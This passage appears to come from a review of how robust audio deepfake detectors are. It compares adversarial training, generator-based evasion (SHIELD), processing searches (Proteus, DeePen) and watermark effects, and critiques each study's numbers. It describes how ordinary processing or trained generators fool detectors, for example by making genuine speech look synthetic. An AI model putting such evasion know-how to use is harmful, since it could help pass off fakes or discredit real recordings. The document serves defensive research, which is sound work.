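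Waveform adversarial training caught far fewer attacked fakes than training with distortions alone. This is surprising because the same approach worked well for recognising speakers and spoken commands. Zhang and colleagues suggest that waveform attacks disrupt too many useful features at once, but poor tuning could also explain the result.

The attacks in this comparison were weak. The waveform attack's perturbations were 58 dB below the speech, and its two steps of 0.00004 could not even carry a sample from the middle of the budget to the limit of 0.0001. An appendix reports results with five steps:

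| Five-step attack | Distortions, real | Distortions, fake | F-SAT, real | F-SAT, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 34.4 | 42.4 | 66.7 | 80.9 |
| Spectrum, 0–8 kHz | 7.5 | 14.9 | 63.8 | 69.4 |
| Spectrum, 4–8 kHz | 35.4 | 36.3 | 96.2 | 93.4 |

F-SAT still helps a great deal, and accuracy barely drops when attacks stay within the frequency range it trains on. When an attacker uses all frequencies, accuracy falls to between 64% and 69%. The paper tests no attack with more than five steps, so accuracy against stronger attacks could be much lower.

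Narrowing the frequency range protected clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same training on all frequencies, the detector caught 81.8% of clean fakes, compared with 96.4% for the 4–8 kHz version. Training on all frequencies also took eight days on an A100 graphics card, compared with two days for the narrower range.

*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* supports the choice of range with a different detector, built on the speech recogniser Whisper. Without adversarial training, the detector's equal error rate on clean audio was 1.19%. Five-step training at 4–8 kHz lowered this to 0.91%, while training on all frequencies gave 1.15% and training below 4 kHz gave 1.28%. Under the adaptive attack below 4 kHz, the error rate was 22.1% for an undefended detector and 7.9% for the full system.

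The same paper argues that ordinary augmentation is harmful, which contradicts the results for RawNet3. Training with noise, speed and volume changes raised Whisper's error from 1.19% to 2.33% on clean recordings and from 3.57% to 4.68% on recordings with those same distortions. Augmentation should at least help against the distortions it uses, so this version was probably badly tuned.

F-SAT also has a limit on telephone audio that more training cannot remove. Traditional telephone lines cut off most sound above about 3.4 kHz, so a detector that depends on higher frequencies loses most of the information it uses.

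### SHIELD and attacks from generator networks

An attacker can train a second network, called a generator, to disguise synthetic speech. Uddin, Khan and colleagues (2025) built three such generators in *SHIELD*. They trained each one to make small changes to a fake recording so that it fools several existing detectors while staying close to the original sound.

One defence assumes that every generator leaves similar traces. It passes each incoming recording through its own generator and compares the result with the original. Real speech should change noticeably because it picks up new traces, whereas disguised fake speech should change less because it already has similar ones.

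A network learns to tell the two cases apart from triplets: a pair of recordings a, its processed copy included, another pair p of the same class, and a pair n of the other class. The loss is

max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m)

where D is the squared distance between embeddings and m is a margin. Uddin and colleagues set m to 0, so the loss vanishes as soon as a lies closer to its own class than to the other. A small classifier then labels the embeddings.

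The table gives accuracy in per cent. The first two columns show averages across seven existing detectors. The last two show SHIELD's accuracy when its own generator has the same design as the attacker's or a different one.

| Dataset | Existing detectors, no attack | Existing detectors, attacked | SHIELD, same generator | SHIELD, different generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 95.5 | 59.8 | 98.1 | 98.8 |
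| In-the-Wild | 99.4 | 38.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| HalfTruth | 98.4 | 51.2 | 99.6 | 98.9 |

These figures do not show robustness to an adaptive attack, because the attack generators were trained against ordinary detectors, not SHIELD. An attacker who knew the defence could train a generator to fool it as well, since all its parts are neural networks with usable gradients.

The last column is also a weaker test than it seems. Uddin and colleagues describe these attacks as unknown, but the generator that changes is the one inside the defence. They do not make clear whether the classifier was trained on recordings from the attacker's generator. SHIELD learns to separate real speech from disguised fakes, so its accuracy does not measure how well it detects undisguised fakes.

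The paper leaves filtering, added noise and timing changes to future work. Real speech that has passed through a neural codec or speech enhancer might also cause problems, because these are generators too and could leave similar traces.

### Searching for everyday processing that fools a detector

Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026), in *Proteus*, describe how the company Resemble AI looks for failures in its detector without using gradients. The company's program applies ordinary audio processing, such as compression, background sound, echo and simulated internet calls, and records how the detector's score changes. It includes 35 kinds of processing in about 110 variants.

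Combining variants can do more damage than applying one, but there are about 1.3 million ways to apply three in a row. The program therefore tries each variant alone first, keeps those that moved the score most, and adds further variants only to these. It also discards any result in which a speech recogniser gets too many words wrong or the speaker no longer sounds like the same person. These checks rejected 72% of the 17,405 combinations, leaving 4,847.

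All of the 100 most effective combinations made real speech look synthetic. The largest changes moved the detector's score by 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone could use such processing to discredit a genuine recording. The search covered only four real and four fake recordings, so it does not establish how common such failures are.

Resemble AI then adds the most damaging combinations to the detector's training data, applying them to both real and fake speech, and runs the search again. Müller and colleagues give no error rates from before or after this retraining, and they withhold the exact settings, so outsiders cannot repeat the search. All three researchers work for Resemble AI, which has a commercial interest in showing that its detector rarely lets fakes through and keeps improving.

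*DeePen* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, provides some of the missing numbers. The researchers applied 17 kinds of processing, one at a time and with random settings, to recordings from ASVspoof 2019. They then retrained a Wav2Vec2-based detector and tested it on other recordings with the same kinds of processing.

| Retraining | Mean accuracy | Accuracy on unprocessed audio |
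|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 99.4% |
| All 17 kinds of processing | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| Nine selected kinds | 94.6% | 99.1% |

Retraining removed most of the errors and barely affected performance on clean audio. Using the nine kinds worked nearly as well as using all 17, but Müller and colleagues had chosen the nine using the same test results, which makes their result look slightly better than it should.

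*DeePen* also tested commercial detectors, and its results only partly agree with the pattern in *Proteus*. When the speed or pitch was changed, the two best systems recognised between 6% and 45% of real recordings but still caught at least 69% of the fakes. After another kind of processing, however, one of these two systems caught only 13% of the fakes in one dataset. It may often be easier to make a detector reject real speech than accept fake speech, but this is not true of every detector or kind of processing.

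### Watermarks

Even processing meant to protect listeners can disturb a detector. Some companies add an inaudible watermark to their audio so that others can check where it came from. In *On the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Audio Watermarking*, Yong, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) added such a watermark, about 39 dB below the signal, to recordings from five datasets. They then ran seven detectors, all trained on ASVspoof 2019, on the watermarked recordings. The table gives equal error rates in per cent for two of them. XLSR+SLS uses a large pretrained speech model, and AASIST is a much smaller network.

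| Dataset | XLSR+SLS, no watermark | XLSR+SLS, watermark | AASIST, no watermark | AASIST, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2021, phone and internet calls | 2.9 | 29.3 | 11.5 | 30.8 |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed audio | 1.9 | 33.9 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| ASVspoof 2024 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 35.5 | 35.6 |
| Fake-or-Real | 5.1 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 23.0 |
| In-the-Wild | 7.5 | 8.1 | 43.0 | 43.9 |

The watermark severely degraded detection on the two ASVspoof 2021 sets and made little difference elsewhere. Yong and colleagues think the 2021 recordings are so clean and uniform that detectors rely on faint cues, which the watermark disturbs. This explanation is not fully convincing, because one of the two sets consists of speech sent over real telephone and internet connections.

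The results on those sets are also suspiciously similar. Without the watermark, the seven detectors' error rates on the call recordings ranged from 2% to 11%, but with it they were all between 29% and 31%. Detectors with such different designs would not normally fail to the same degree. An error in processing or labelling a fixed share of the files would produce this pattern, and the paper does not rule one out.

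Yong and colleagues also report that losses were generally larger when the embeddings moved further, but there are clear exceptions. On In-the-Wild, the watermark moved XLSR+SLS's embeddings of fake speech by an average cosine distance of 0.22 and raised its error by less than a point. On the 2021 call recordings, it moved AASIST's by only 0.06 and raised the error by 19 points. As with the pretrained speech models, the error depends on whether embeddings cross the decision boundary, which distance alone does not determine.

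### Known failures or worst cases?

Retraining on discovered failures covers changes that gradient-based adversarial training usually leaves out. For example, delaying a steady 200 Hz tone by 2.5 milliseconds, half its period, flips the sign of every sample. The difference between the two versions then has twice the norm of the tone, an SNR of −6 dB. A 30 dB SNR budget allows a difference of only 3.2% of the norm, so the delay exceeds the budget by a factor of more than 60, even though a listener would not notice it. Changes in speed, echo and compression can alter the waveform as much.

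The weakness of this approach is that defenders must anticipate each kind of processing, although protection does carry over between related kinds. In *DeePen*, retraining on pitch changes raised accuracy by 23 points against pitch changes and 29 points against speed changes. Unrelated kinds benefit much less. Retraining on Gaussian noise added only 0.1 points against echo.

A retrained detector may fail in different ways from the one it replaces. *Proteus* therefore searches for failures again after each round of retraining, while adversarial training computes new perturbations for every batch. Neither *DeePen* nor *Proteus* reports a gradient attack on a retrained detector, so their results are not evidence that the retrained detectors resist PGD.

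Gradient-based training searches for the worst change to each recording within a set budget. It can find changes that nobody has thought of, but none outside that budget. Alavi's experiments show how much this limit matters. An attacker who fitted a filter to each detector raised the standard detector's error on In-the-Wild from 11.0% to 37.2%. After one-step adversarial training with additive noise at 30 dB, the error under this attack was higher still, at 44.9%. Only one untuned version of the noise training was tested, and multi-step training might do better.

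The two approaches can be combined. Alavi also trained the detector with filters that a gradient search kept adjusting to fool it, to find the worst case within a realistic kind of processing. This lowered the error under attack to 27.8%, compared with 36.7% for training with random filters. Training took only about 3% longer than with random filters, but the error on unattacked In-the-Wild recordings rose from 11.0% to 13.1%.

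None of these methods supplies examples from speech generators that do not exist yet, and fitting old generators closely can itself weaken a detector. In a smaller follow-up, Alavi changed only the rule for choosing which saved version of the standard detector to keep. The usual rule used fakes from generators in the training data, while the new one also counted errors on fakes from generators outside it, with and without a short attack. The new rule usually picked a version from much earlier in training. On fakes from generators used in neither training nor selection, the standard detector's error under the filter attack fell from 47.4% to 18.3%. The detector trained on worst-case filters reached 19.5% under the same rule, but its error on clean speech was twice as high.
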